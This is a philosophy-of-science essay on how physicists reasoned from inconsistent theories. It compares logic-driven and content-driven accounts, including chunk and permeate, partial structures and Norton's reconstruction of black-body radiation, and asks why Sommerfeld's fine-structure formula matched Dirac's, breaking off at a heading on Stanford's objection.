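Physicists who combined quantum rules with classical electrodynamics derived particular numbers and agreed about which ones followed, even though classical logic allows anything to be derived from contradictory assumptions. Philosophers who take the logic-driven approach to explaining this look for restrictions on inference that would permit the physicists' derivations and block the others. Those who take the content-driven approach keep classical logic and try to show that the derivations used only parts of the assumptions that are consistent with each other.

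*The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation* (Norton 1987) makes a detailed case for the content-driven approach. Norton also objects that the logic-driven approach does not match how practising scientists reason. But one of the main logical accounts hardly changes the logic.

### Keeping the assumptions apart

The proof that a contradiction implies everything uses the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. A logic that tolerates contradictions must give up or restrict this step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains. This is a serious drawback, because physicists reason this way whenever they rule out one of two possibilities.

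Another option is to keep the usual rules but limit which claims people may combine. In 1980 Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom described a system in which P can be true in one consistent collection of claims, and Q in another, without "P and Q" being true. Norton replies that the early quantum physicists did combine claims from different collections, since they derived Planck's law for the light in a hot oven by multiplying a classical formula by a quantum one. An accurate account therefore has to allow some results from different collections to be combined, but not others.

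Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed an account of this kind in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004). They split the assumptions into sets, or chunks, each consistent on its own. They specify which sentences may pass, or permeate, from one set to another, and they name one set as the output. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Derive consequences within each set by ordinary logic.
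2. Add the permitted consequences of each set to the sets that may receive them.
3. Repeat both steps as often as necessary.
4. Count as conclusions only what appears in the output set.

Brown and Priest first applied this to the early calculus. To find the slope of the curve y = x², seventeenth-century mathematicians increased x by a tiny amount dx and divided the change in y by dx. They needed dx to be non-zero when they divided by it, and then they treated it as zero. Brown and Priest put these two assumptions in different sets. In the first set dx is not zero, so the division is allowed:

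[(x + dx)² − x²] / dx = (2x dx + dx²) / dx = 2x + dx.

The equation "slope = 2x + dx" then passes to the second set, where dx is zero, so the slope is 2x. This never requires dividing by zero, because the division takes place only in the first set, where dx is not zero.

The result depends on which equations pass from the first set to the second. The first set also implies that dx × (1/dx) = 1. If that equation passed too, the second set would imply that zero times something is 1, although zero times anything is zero.

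Someone has to choose which results may pass from one set of assumptions to another, because consistency with the receiving set is not a sufficient guide. *Chunk and permeate II* (Brown and Priest 2015) shows that letting through every sentence consistent with the receiving set brings back the explosion. In the first set dx is not zero, so that set implies "if dx is zero, then Q" for any Q. If Q is consistent with the second set, so is this conditional, and the rule lets it through. But in the second set dx *is* zero, so Q follows. If the second set leaves some question open, the same argument gives both answers to it.

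### Two sets for Bohr's atom

For Bohr's hydrogen atom, Brown and Priest put the stationary states and Planck's rule for the emitted light in a quantum set. They put classical electrodynamics, which physicists needed to interpret the spectra, in a separate set.

For example, the quantum set implies that an electron dropping from the third state to the second emits light with a frequency of about 4.57 × 10¹⁴ per second, if we use the measured Rydberg constant. We pass this frequency to the classical set and divide the speed of light by it to get a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. A diffraction grating, which is a plate with many fine parallel slits, produces a bright line of this light where the paths from neighbouring slits differ by 656 nanometres. If the slits are 2,000 nanometres apart, the line appears about 19 degrees away from the straight-through direction. The classical set also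 implies that accelerating charges radiate, but it contains no claims about electrons in stationary states, so we can't use it to derive the collapse of the atom.

Brown and Priest start from the rule that angular momentum comes in whole multiples of h/2π, so they can derive the energy levels without electrodynamics. Bohr's preferred derivation needs a result from classical electrodynamics for its argument about very large orbits. To model that derivation, one would have to add this result to the quantum set while excluding the classical result that orbiting electrons lose energy.

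The account does not depend on whether anyone believed the conflicting assumptions. In *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, Brown (2017) answers Vickers's point about use without belief by arguing that people who reason from contradictory premises without believing them need to avoid deriving everything just as much as people who believe them.

### What the separation explains

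Chunk and permeate shows that a person can reason from contradictory premises with ordinary logic and get definite results. It also locates the contradiction, which would appear only if certain sentences crossed between the sets. However, Brown accepts that no formal test settles how to divide the assumptions or what to let through. Logicians decide by looking at which inferences scientists made and which they refused to make. A structure fitted to those inferences will reproduce them, but it does not explain why they led to correct predictions.

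Chris Mortensen, one of the method's developers, has a related doubt. *Chunk and permeate III* (Benham, Mortensen and Priest, 2014) applies the method to the delta function that Paul Dirac used in quantum mechanics. This "function" is zero everywhere except at one point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. In a note, Mortensen disagrees with Brown and Priest about what such a reconstruction achieves. We normally believe a conclusion because we believe all the premises that led to it. Someone who keeps the premises apart does not fully accept them together, so in Mortensen's view the method helps people discover results but does not justify them, at least in pure mathematics. He points out that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent treatment of Dirac's function until Laurent Schwartz found one.

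In the calculus, a later consistent theory does explain the success. Non-standard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the twentieth century, treats dx as a nonzero number smaller than every ordinary positive number. The quotient is again 2x + dx, but instead of setting dx to zero, one takes the closest ordinary number, which is 2x. The old step was harmless because dropping dx never changes the answer by any ordinary amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the close parallel between the two methods but leaves open which one explains more. Non-standard analysis seems to explain more, because it gives a reason for letting this particular equation through.

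Brown would reply that we must not read later theories back into earlier ones. Newton did not have non-standard analysis, and mathematicians had good evidence that his methods were reliable long before anyone made them consistent. This is right about the history, but Newton could have evidence that his methods were reliable without being able to explain why they were.

*Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus* (Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer, 2017) finds conceptual and technical faults in Brown and Priest's treatment of the calculus. It proposes a logic in which a result may pass from one part of the reasoning to another only if it causes no inconsistency. This makes the choice of which results to pass less arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee that the assumptions are true, since consistent assumptions can be false.

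Brown's example from climate science shows the same gap in a case where nobody disputes the underlying physics. A global climate model divides the world into cells too large to represent local hills and valleys, so researchers run a finer regional model inside it. At regular intervals they overwrite the temperatures and pressures along the regional model's edge with values based partly on the global model. The old and new values contradict each other. Brown keeps the two models in separate sets, relabels the corrected state, and passes it back to the regional model as a new starting point. This describes the procedure accurately, but to explain why the forecasts are any good, we have to say that both models roughly describe the same air, which is a claim about their content.

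Brown thinks the aim in such cases is to preserve reliability rather than truth. Instrumentalists can accept this without changing their view, since they require only reliable predictions from a model.

### Theories with gaps

Many philosophers represent a theory by its models in the logician's sense, the structures of objects and relations in which all the theory's sentences are true. An inconsistent theory has no such models. Da Costa and French therefore changed the account of truth to allow *partial structures*, which can leave open whether a relation holds between certain objects.

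Vickers (2009) explains partial truth with simple cases in *Can Partial Structures Accommodate Inconsistent Science?* In an ordinary structure, a property either applies to an object or does not. In a partial structure, this can also be undecided. A sentence is *partially true* in a partial structure if some way of deciding the undecided cases makes it true. Suppose the structure contains one object, and it is undecided whether the object has property P. Then "something has P" and "nothing has P" are both partially true, because we could decide the case either way, even though the two sentences can never be true together.

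French applied this to Bohr's atom by counting the stationary states among the undecided matters, arguing that nobody in 1913 properly understood them. For example, if we leave open whether an electron in a stationary state radiates, then both "all accelerating charges radiate" and "electrons in stationary states do not radiate" are partially true.

Vickers agrees that partial structures can represent inconsistent theories, but doubts that we learn much from this. A structure in which everything is undecided makes almost any theory partially true, though he does not count that as an objection, since some partial structures are much more informative than others. His main objection is that we have to choose a list of assumptions before we can look for structures that fit it. Partial structures cannot settle how much of electrodynamics belongs on the list for Bohr's theory. If the list includes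 only Coulomb's law from electrodynamics, ordinary structures are enough, as Bartelborth showed.

Margaret Morrison raised a different worry, that we may not know which matters to leave undecided. Vickers replies on behalf of da Costa and French that nobody has to choose, because they can represent a theory by the whole class of partial structures that fit it, with gaps in different places. This answers Morrison but makes definite predictions harder to explain. If it is undecided whether electrons in stationary states radiate, then "these atoms collapse" and "these atoms are stable" may both be partially true. Physicists relied on one of these sentences and ignored the other, and partial truth does not explain why. An instrumentalist has no reason to object to partial structures, since they can record what scientists left open without implying anything about atoms.

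### Letting the user decide

Frisch thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the people who use models. In *Models and scientific representations* (Frisch, 2014), he argues that users help construct models as well as apply them, and that once we make their role explicit, a model with inconsistent assumptions can still represent its target.

His main example, from a book of 2005, is the classical electrodynamics of point charges, which are charged particles with no size. The theory uses Maxwell's equations to calculate the fields that charges produce, and the Lorentz force law to calculate how charges move in a field. Frisch uses the shorter version of the force law, without the charge's own field. Suppose that a charge moves steadily, that an outside field then accelerates it for a while, and that it afterwards moves steadily again. The conflict arises in these steps:

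1. By the Lorentz force law and Newton's law of motion, all the work that the outside field does on the charge goes into the charge's kinetic energy.
2. By Maxwell's equations, the charge radiates energy while it accelerates.
3. Energy is conserved, so the work must equal the gain in kinetic energy plus the energy radiated.

Lines 1 and 3 imply that the radiated energy is zero, whereas line 2 implies that it is more than zero.

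Frisch observes that physicists use only some of the equations for any given system, and choose them according to what they want to know. An engineer designing a radio transmitter takes the currents as given and uses Maxwell's equations to calculate the waves. Someone designing an old-fashioned television tube takes the fields as given and uses the force law to calculate the electrons' paths, so neither designer runs into the contradiction.

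He also uses the case to argue against partial structures. As he understands them, some particles would obey Maxwell's equations and others the force law, whereas physicists think that all the equations are approximately true of every classical system of charges and fields. Vickers replies that a partial structure need not divide the particles in this way. He constructs three sentences that cannot all be true, and a partial structure whose gaps we can fill to make any two of them true. Choosing which gaps to fill then corresponds to the physicist's choice of equations.

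Gordon Belot and Muller gave the main reply to Frisch in 2007. They argued that he had combined the wrong assumptions and that a consistent set should replace them. Muller defended the full force law by arguing that physicists neglect the charge's own field only because its effect is tiny.

When an electron moves at a thousand kilometres a second (about a third of one per cent of the speed of light) along a field of a million volts per metre, the standard formula for a slow charge predicts that it radiates about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. The field does work on the electron at a rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ watts, so the force law leaves out roughly one part in a trillion of the energy. In a synchrotron, where fast electrons travel around a ring, physicists cannot ignore the radiation.

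This estimate explains the success of the simpler force law better than the user's choice does. Users choose well because they know, or have learned from experience, when the neglected effect is small, and its size depends on how charges and fields behave, not on anyone's decision. Frisch describes a real feature of scientific practice, and an instrumentalist can accept his whole description. But both realists and instrumentalists can ask why some choices work and others fail, and in this case the content of the equations explains why.

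### Black-body radiation without the contradiction

Norton applied the content-driven approach to a harder case, where the same derivation uses both conflicting assumptions. When light fills a closed oven at a steady temperature, the amount of energy at each frequency depends only on the temperature, not on the oven's shape or the material of its walls. Physicists call this light black-body radiation. Planck pictured the light exchanging energy with electric resonators, charges that oscillate at fixed frequencies.

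A typical early derivation of Planck's law combined four results. Let u be the energy of the light per unit of volume and frequency, ν its frequency, T the temperature, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy.

1. From classical electrodynamics, Planck had found that u = (8πν²/c³)U, where U is the average energy of a resonator of frequency ν. In deriving this he assumed that a resonator's energy can vary continuously.
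2. The quantum postulate allows a resonator only the energies 0, q, 2q, 3q and so on. Statistical mechanics then gives the average U = q / (e^(q/kT) − 1).
3. Putting this average into line 1 gives u = (8πν²/c³) × q / (e^(q/kT) − 1).
4. Wien's displacement law, another classical result, requires u to equal ν³ multiplied by some function of ν/T alone. This holds only if q is proportional to ν, so q = hν.

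The result is Planck's law, u = (8πhν³/c³) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1), which agrees with experiment. But line 1 assumes continuous energies, which is inconsistent with line 2.

If the energies were continuous, q would shrink to zero and the average energy in line 2 would become kT. Line 1 would then give u = 8πν²kT/c³, which grows without limit as the frequency rises. This classical formula differs from Planck's law by only half a per cent where hν is a hundredth of kT, but gives about 2,200 times too much energy where hν is ten times kT.

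Physicists of the time handled the conflict by using some classical results and avoiding others. They freely used Wien's law and Planck's resonator formula in the quantum calculation, but nobody used the classical average energy kT. Norton describes this as careful but unspoken control over which classical results could be used, and then asks why the ones they used were safe.

He answers that physicists had assumed far more classical electrodynamics than they needed. He replaces it with a few properties of radiation. Radiation has no rest mass and comes in types that differ in frequency. Light of different frequencies and directions can mix and separate again without using energy. A beam of a single frequency has the same ratio of energy to frequency for all observers who move steadily relative to one another. He adds the quantum postulate and the requirement that radiation with h = 0 is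 ordinary classical radiation.

Classical electrodynamics implies all the properties in the list except the quantum postulate. It also implies that the energy of radiation varies continuously, but Norton leaves that out. Instead of a continuous classical wave, he makes the weaker assumption that there is something with a frequency and certain other properties, whether or not its energy comes in steps.

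Wien's law can be derived without assuming that energy is continuous, by an argument that works equally well if energy is quantised. The entropy of a beam, a measure of how far its energy is spread out at the microscopic level, could depend on its energy E and its frequency ν. Observers in steady relative motion disagree about E and ν but agree about the entropy. The entropy must therefore depend on a combination of E and ν that they also agree about, and the only such combination is E/ν. Norton says this dependence on E/ν is essentially the whole content of Wien's law.

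A similar argument shows that the number of ways light can oscillate in the oven, per unit of volume and frequency, is proportional to ν². Norton uses the classical case to set the constant, which gives 8πν²/c³. Multiplying this by the average energy of each oscillation gives Planck's law. After adding matching assumptions about resonators, he also recovers the formula in line 1 without assuming that the resonators' energy is continuous.

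Two classical results, Wien's law and the resonator formula, hold for every value of h, so they were safe to use in the quantum calculation even though physicists had proved them only for h = 0. A third, the average energy kT, holds only when h is zero, so using it would have given a false result.

Norton does not claim that this makes the original proofs valid. A result may hold for quantised energies even if the only known proof assumes continuous ones. Max von Laue did not publish the argument about moving observers until 1943, so the physicists of 1900 to 1910 could not have cited it. Einstein had a partial justification much earlier. In 1905 he suggested that classical electrodynamics is correct only for averages over time, and he later added that Planck's resonator formula was, strictly speaking, a separate assumption.

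Norton shows that his smaller theory is free of the obvious contradiction, and conjectures that it is consistent. He also warns against a trivial version of his method. An inconsistent theory implies everything, so it always contains a consistent part that gives the desired prediction, namely the prediction itself. He avoids this by cutting down electrodynamics before adding the quantum postulate.

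This goes further than redescribing the derivation, because it gives a reason why the imported results were correct. It also gives the realist some help with the quantum postulate. Poincaré and Paul Ehrenfest showed in 1911 and 1912 that, given a fairly general statistical account of the oscillators, Planck's law requires discrete energies. Let w(E) be the weight that the statistics gives to energy E, and write β for 1/kT. The average energy at each temperature determines the function

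Z(β) = ∫ w(E) e^(−βE) dE

up to a constant factor. If the average is the one in line 2, then Z(β) = 1 + e^(−βq) + e^(−2βq) + …, and this determines w(E) in turn. All the weight must fall on the energies 0, q, 2q and so on. So within this statistical account, the measured spectrum rules out continuous energies. An instrumentalist can accept the mathematics and still decline to believe the statistical account, but can no longer treat the quantum postulate as one of several equally good ways to get the formula.

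### Less specific properties

Norton's reconstruction concerns a single theory. In 1988, Joel Smith gave a more general description, in which scientists *entertain* contradictory statements, a weaker attitude than believing them. We can have good evidence for each of two statements that cannot both be true. It is then rational to keep using both, provided we mark them as suspect and look for a weaker statement that fits the same evidence.

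Smith gives the example of a mechanic who hears a regular clicking in an engine. In the past, such a sound has come from a worn bearing knocking against the crankshaft. But a worn bearing would lower the oil pressure, and the pressure is normal. The mechanic can make the weaker claim that *something* is knocking against the crankshaft, and look for another part that could do so without lowering the oil pressure.

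Smith's scientific example is the early wave theory of light. Its supporters assumed that light waves are longitudinal, meaning that they vibrate along the direction of travel, as sound does. To explain polarisation, they also assumed that light is not the same on all sides of that direction, although a longitudinal wave would be. According to Smith, the evidence for the first assumption supported only the weaker claim that light is some kind of wave, which is consistent with polarisation. Saatsi accepts this as an illustration but doubts that it is a real case of an inconsistent model, because the two assumptions did not appear together in any one derivation. He also complains that Smith never explains in general what weakening a statement means.

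Saatsi tries to provide this through an account of properties. One property is less specific than another if anything that has the second must have the first. Being coloured is less specific than being red, and weighing between 9 and 11 kilograms is less specific than weighing 10. If a model attributes conflicting properties to its target, we replace some of them with less specific ones until the conflict disappears, then check whether the same mathematical steps still lead to the same predictions. If they do, and the target really has the less specific properties, Saatsi calls the original model *inferentially veridical*. The scientists were wrong about some details, but the derivation did not depend on them.

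His example of light travelling along a stick and back illustrates this. We can weaken the assumption that the stick keeps a constant length to say that its length changes by no more than 0.00002 units, and weaken the two conflicting figures to say that the length on each trip is between 0.99999 and 1.00001. These claims are consistent, and since the speed of light is 1, they imply that the round trip takes between 1.99998 and 2.00002 units of time, a range that contains all the sensible answers. The absurd answer of 700 no longer follows, because deriving it requires the full contradiction between a constant length and a changing one.

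Norton's case fits the same description, because both classical and quantised radiation have the properties in his list. Physicists who thought in classical terms could therefore attribute those properties to light correctly. Saatsi adds that the excess detail may have been useful. Suppose a scientist is studying a system with longitudinal waves but has only ever met transverse ones, which vibrate across the direction of travel. She may have to start with a transverse wave because she cannot yet imagine any other kind, but she may still derive correct results that depend only on its being a wave.

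Saatsi grants that an antirealist could adopt this framework. He says realism also requires arguing that the correct properties really explain the predictions, and that this explanation justifies belief in those properties. If a consistent model leads to the same predictions by the same steps, that removes the logical puzzle, and an instrumentalist can welcome the consistent model as a better tool. But explaining why the predictions come true requires the further claim that the target has the less specific properties, since valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. This claim makes the account a realist explanation rather than just a more economical redescription of the derivation.

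It is also unclear how far to weaken a model. A constructive empiricist could weaken it until only properties of observable things are left. Saatsi's requirement that the same mathematical steps still work limits this somewhat, because those steps usually involve unobserved quantities such as the energy of a resonator. But an instrumentalist can use these quantities in a calculation without believing in them, so the limit is not a reason to believe in them.

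The same requirement makes Bohr's atom a harder case than black-body radiation. Bohr calculated the atom's discrete energies from the speed and distance of an electron circling the nucleus, so his derivation depends on the orbits. The obvious way to weaken his model is to keep the energies and drop the orbits, but a realist who does this needs another derivation of the same energy levels, one that starts from something less specific than an electron moving in a circle.

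## What later quantum mechanics says about the early successes

The quantum mechanics that Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger developed in 1925 and 1926 gives hydrogen the same energy levels as Bohr's model. But in the usual form of the theory, an electron in a stationary state has a definite energy and no path around the nucleus. If we trust the later theory, we can use it to tell which of Bohr's assumptions were true. A realist then has to show that those assumptions are enough to derive his predictions.

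### Ionised helium without orbits

In 2000 Norton returned to a derivation that Bohr had given in a lecture at the end of 1913, and removed the orbits from almost all of it. Vickers sets out the result as a possible defence of realism:

1. An electron bound to a nucleus can stay in any of a series of stationary states, whose energies depend on a whole number n.
2. When the electron drops to a lower state, the frequency of the light is the difference in energy divided by h.
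3. Hydrogen's lines obey Balmer's formula. Together with lines 1 and 2, this implies that freeing an electron from state n takes an energy W = hR/n².
4. When n is very large, the light from a drop to the next state has the frequency that classical electrodynamics predicts for an electron with that energy, √(2W³/m) / (πZe²).
5. By line 3, the same light has a frequency close to 2R/n³. Equating the two gives R = 2π²mZ²e⁴/h³.

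With Z = 1 this is Bohr's value for hydrogen. The classical frequency is off by about 17 per cent for a drop from n = 10 to n = 9, but by only 0.015 per cent for a drop from n = 10,000 to n = 9,999. Nothing in the list conflicts with later quantum mechanics, which also has states of definite energy and the same frequency rule.

Discrete energies and the frequency rule are not quite enough to extend the prediction from hydrogen to helium. The realist has to change Z to 2 and also assume that helium's energies follow the 1/n² pattern, because Balmer's formula describes only hydrogen. Bohr derived the pattern from orbits, but Whittaker's dimensional argument gives it without them, if the energies of both atoms depend in the same way on n, h, m and the strength of the attraction, Ze², and on nothing else. The realist's extra assumption about helium is also true in the quantum mechanics of 1926.

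In 2012 Vickers raised two doubts about this defence. Line 4 seems to assume that the electron really does circle the nucleus when n is large. Bohr also pictured the nucleus wobbling as the electron went round it when he corrected the helium prediction for the motion of the nucleus. Vickers left both problems to the selective realists, and warned them that it would not help if most of the assumptions were true. If a derivation needs five assumptions and one of them is badly false, the truth of the other four does not explain its success.

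The realist can probably answer both doubts. Line 4 needs only a claim about the frequency of the light, which is true in quantum mechanics even though Bohr's reason for it was not. The ratio between the helium and hydrogen constants, which was Bohr's most accurate prediction, does not depend on line 4 at all, since the argument from dimensions already gives the factor of Z². As for the nucleus, it is enough that it and the electron have equal and opposite momenta, p and −p. Their kinetic energies then add up to

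p²/2m + p²/2M = p²/2μ,

where μ is the reduced mass. This equation holds in quantum mechanics too, where neither particle follows a path.

However, Vickers (2018) points out in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that physicists soon had another way to derive the helium lines. By 1915 Sommerfeld, William Wilson and Jun Ishiwara had generalised Bohr's quantum condition so that it gave the energy levels without Balmer's formula. The new derivation relied more heavily on orbits, and Sommerfeld used it to make a prediction that is much harder for a realist to explain.

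### Sommerfeld's formula

Sommerfeld let the electron move in an ellipse, so that both its distance r from the nucleus and its angle φ change. He required the momentum belonging to each, added up over a full cycle, to be a whole multiple of h:

∮ p_φ dφ = kh and ∮ p_r dr = n_r h.

The first condition is Bohr's rule for angular momentum. The second restricts how elongated the ellipse can be. The orbit is a circle if n_r is 0, and for a given k it becomes more elongated as n_r increases. In ordinary mechanics the energy depends only on the length of the ellipse, and the two conditions make that length depend only on the sum n = n_r + k. All ellipses with the same n therefore have the same energy, which explains why Bohr got the right levels by considering only circles.

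Relativity separates these energies slightly. An electron on a long ellipse passes close to the nucleus at high speed, where relativistic effects are stronger than they are anywhere on the circle. The ellipse also stops closing on itself and slowly turns, so the electron traces out a rosette. Sommerfeld's energies follow in four steps:

1. In relativity, the energy E of the electron, including its rest energy mc², satisfies (E + Ze²/r)² = p²c² + m²c⁴.
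2. The momentum has a part along the radius and a part around the nucleus, so p² = p_r² + (kh/2π)²/r². Solving for the radial part gives p_r² = (E² − m²c⁴)/c² + 2EZe²/(c²r) − (h/2π)²(k² − α²Z²)/r².
3. Putting this into the second quantum condition gives n_r + √(k² − α²Z²) = αZE / √(m²c⁴ − E²).
4. Solving for E gives E = mc² [1 + α²Z² / (n_r + √(k² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2).

Here m is the electron's rest mass, c is the speed of light and Z is the charge of the nucleus in units of e. The radial number n_r can be 0, 1, 2, …, and the angular number k can be 1, 2, 3, …. The fine-structure constant, α = 2πe²/hc, is about 1/137. In nonrelativistic mechanics, line 2 has k² instead of k² − α²Z².

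Because α² is so small, we can expand the formula and keep the largest terms:

E ≈ mc² − (hRZ²/n²) [1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)].

Without the part containing α, this is the rest energy minus Bohr's energy. Hydrogen's second level has two orbits, an ellipse with k = 1 and a circle with k = 2. The last bracket is 5/4 for the ellipse and 1/4 for the circle, so their energies differ by hRα²/16. Spectroscopists usually divide such differences by hc, which gives a number of waves per centimetre. R/c is about 109,678 per centimetre and α² is about 1/18,779, so the splitting is

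109,678 / (18,779 × 16) ≈ 0.365 per centimetre.

In hydrogen's red line, at 656 nanometres, this separates the components by about 0.016 nanometres.

In 1928 Dirac published a relativistic quantum theory of the electron. It has no elliptical orbits, but its electron has spin, an angular momentum of half a unit (the unit being h/2π) that does not come from motion around the nucleus. The number j measures the total angular momentum, from spin and motion together, and can be 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on. Dirac's theory gives the energies

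E = mc² [1 + α²Z² / (n − (j + ½) + √((j + ½)² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2).

With k = j + ½ and n_r = n − k, this is exactly Sommerfeld's formula. In the second level, the energy Sommerfeld gave the ellipse belongs to states with j = 1/2, and the energy he gave the circle belongs to states with j = 3/2. The formula is not quite true of hydrogen. Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found in 1947 that two of the states with j = 1/2 differ in energy by about a tenth of the splitting between the j = 1/2 and j = 3/2 energies. Neither theory predicts this difference, so it does not explain why they agree.

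### How strong the evidence was in 1916

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had seen in 1887 that one of hydrogen's lines is double, so Sommerfeld did not discover the splitting. In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, Schindler argues that Sommerfeld introduced ellipses to accommodate it. Bohr had already found that relativity with circular orbits accounted for only a third of the deviations from Balmer's formula that W. E. Curtis measured in 1914, and had suggested non-circular orbits as a remedy. Schindler therefore denies that the introduction of ellipses counts as a novel success.

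That seems right about the existence of extra lines but not about their spacing. Sommerfeld could choose to allow elliptical orbits, but he could not adjust the spacing of their energies, because α depends only on e, h and c. Vickers makes this distinction too, and counts the numerical agreement as novel. Sommerfeld also predicted the fine structure of ionised helium, where the splitting of a given level is 2⁴ = 16 times as wide as in hydrogen and so easier to measure. Friedrich Paschen wrote to him in May 1916 that his own measurements confirmed the predictions.

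Einstein had called Sommerfeld's work a revelation in February and Bohr had praised it in March, so Schindler concludes that Paschen's result cannot have persuaded them. But in August, after Paschen's letter, Einstein told Sommerfeld that only his work had made Bohr's ideas completely convincing. Planck compared Sommerfeld's achievement to the prediction of Neptune from irregularities in another planet's orbit.

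The agreement with experiment was less straightforward than these reactions suggest. Sommerfeld's formula gives energies, but predicting a spectrum also requires knowing which drops between them occur and how bright each line is. Hydrogen's third level has three energies and its second has two, which would allow six components in the red line. The predictions would be wrong if every such drop occurred, so physicists added selection rules, which forbid some drops, and intensity rules, which make some lines weaker than others. A rule that k must change by exactly one leaves three components in the red line, whereas Dirac's theory allows five. The historian Helge Kragh has counted six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926 that differ only in these rules, and none of them fitted all the data.

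Schindler adds that Ernst Gehrcke and E. Lau challenged Paschen's accuracy with new measurements in 1920. Defenders of the theory had reasonable replies. Hendrik Kramers, for example, had argued in 1919 that stray electric fields in the apparatus would distort the pattern. But because defenders could adjust the rules for brightness, a fit between theory and spectrum was a weaker test than the formula's precision suggests.

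Vickers rejects the reply, which a realist could make, that these problems and the rapid changes in atomic physics at the time made it too early to believe any part of the theory. Physicists were struggling with heavier atoms and with magnetic fields, but their theory of an undisturbed atom with one electron hardly changed for nine years, apart from the rules for spectral lines. Heisenberg still thought in February 1925 that the theory of the hydrogen atom was in good shape. A modern realist who gives the anomalies more weight than the physicists did does so knowing that the theory failed. In any case, this caution would justify not believing Sommerfeld's theory, but it wouldn't explain how he arrived at Dirac's formula.

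### Luck and cancelling errors

Many physicists have put it down to luck. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". To do better, according to Vickers, in *Sommerfeld’s Miracle*, the realist must show that Sommerfeld's derivation can work without orbits and that Dirac's can work without spin. Vickers had argued in 2012 that this was almost certainly impossible:

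1. Suppose that the assumptions Sommerfeld got right are enough to derive the formula.
2. Those assumptions are also part of modern quantum mechanics, so they are enough to derive it there.
3. They do not include spin, so modern physicists do not need spin to derive the formula.
4. But they do need it, since the standard explanation of the splitting is that the electron's spin interacts with its motion around the nucleus.
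5. So Sommerfeld must have relied on something false.

Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam proposed that he made two errors which happen to cancel. He neglected both the wave nature of the electron and its spin. In 2003 Stefan Keppeler supported this with a calculation in semi-classical mechanics, a method between classical and quantum physics that keeps the paths of particles but takes some account of waves. In this method the quantum conditions have an extra half:

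∮ p_φ dφ = (n_φ + ½)h and ∮ p_r dr = (n_r + ½)h, where n_φ and n_r can each be 0, 1, 2 and so on.

With the extra half, the angular number k for hydrogen's second level is 1/2 or 3/2 instead of 1 or 2. The values of n/k are 4 and 4/3, which differ by 8/3, where Sommerfeld's values differ by 1. This gives a splitting of 0.97 per centimetre, which is far too large. Spin then raises or lowers the angular number by another half, which makes it a whole number again and restores the correct splitting. Sommerfeld's numbers were whole from the start because he left out both halves.

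In 2012 Vickers objected to the phrase "two errors cancelling", because removing the errors from Sommerfeld's theory would leave no derivation at all, rather than a correct one. His complaint about the wording is fair, but it does not affect Keppeler's calculation, which shows that including waves but not spin makes the answer worse.

### The argument from shared structure

Vickers changed his mind about whether the realist could succeed. His later argument draws on Lawrence Biedenharn, a physicist who compared the two derivations in 1983 and denied that Sommerfeld's success was blind luck. The argument starts with the energy levels that Bohr and Schrödinger agree about, before relativity comes in. Schrödinger's equation can be written in the form

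(1/2m)(∇S)² + U + ∂S/∂t = (iħ/2m)∇²S,

where U is the electron's potential energy, ħ is h/2π, and S is a quantity whose rate of change from place to place plays the part of momentum. If the right-hand side is zero, this is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, one of the standard ways of writing classical mechanics. Vickers then reasons as follows:

1. The right-hand side makes no difference to Bohr's energies, because the semi-classical method leaves it out and still gives them. For this purpose it is idle.
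2. The extra halves in the quantum conditions make no difference either. Bohr's energies depend only on the sum of the two numbers, and the new sum, n_φ + n_r + 1, is still a whole number.
3. Two errors can cancel only if each would change the answer on its own. Neither does, so the success before relativity was not a case of cancelling errors.
4. Relativity alters the old and the new theory in the same basic way, so the relation between them survives. Keppeler's own work shows that the semi-classical version of Dirac's theory still gives the fine-structure formula exactly.
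5. Dirac did not assume spin. It emerged when he made quantum mechanics relativistic, just as the turning of the ellipse emerged when Sommerfeld made the orbits relativistic. Each supplies what the theory needs to conserve angular momentum.

For the last step, Vickers cites a parallel Biedenharn found between Sommerfeld's theory and Dirac's. Sommerfeld simplified his calculation by describing the atom from a rotating point of view, from which the rosette looks like a closed ellipse. The corresponding change of description in Dirac's theory removes spin from the equation, and in the classical limit it becomes Sommerfeld's rotation. Vickers adds that a realist should not treat spin as a basic property of electrons anyway, because it is not one in at least some versions of David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics. He concludes that Sommerfeld's theory contained enough true structure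 to account for its success.

The first three steps are persuasive. Physicists in 1915 could have checked the second one themselves and seen that the helium lines gave them little reason to prefer Sommerfeld's exact quantum conditions to the alternative with halves.

The fourth step is weaker, because with relativity the energy no longer depends only on the sum. The angular number also appears by itself, under the square root, so the extra halves change the splitting from 0.365 to 0.97. Vickers acknowledges that the semi-classical method gives the wrong formula without spin. He replies that this method is a separate theory with its own notion of spin, and that nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what is left. But he relies on the same method when it supports him, to show that part of Dirac's theory is idle.

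We can also test the role of spin without changing Dirac's theory. Another relativistic wave equation, the Klein–Gordon equation, describes particles without spin. Schrödinger tried it on hydrogen in 1925, and it gives the wrong splitting of 0.97. It is the right equation for pions, spinless charged particles that can take an electron's place in an atom. Sommerfeld's derivation doesn't include spin, so it gives the same formula for a pion as for an electron, with only the mass changed. That formula is wrong for pions, even if we ignore the nuclear forces that also act on them.

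So making a wave theory relativistic gives Sommerfeld's result for particles with spin one half, but the fifth step seems to require that the result follow automatically, whatever the spin. Sommerfeld was right about how relativity changes the angular part of the problem, since replacing the square of the angular number by that square minus α²Z² works for both electrons and pions. He was also right that k is a whole number for electrons, but his theory doesn't explain why. The realist can therefore explain part of Sommerfeld's success, but the rest remains a coincidence, as the physicists held, unless Biedenharn's parallel turns out to explain the whole numbers as well.

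### Stanford's objection

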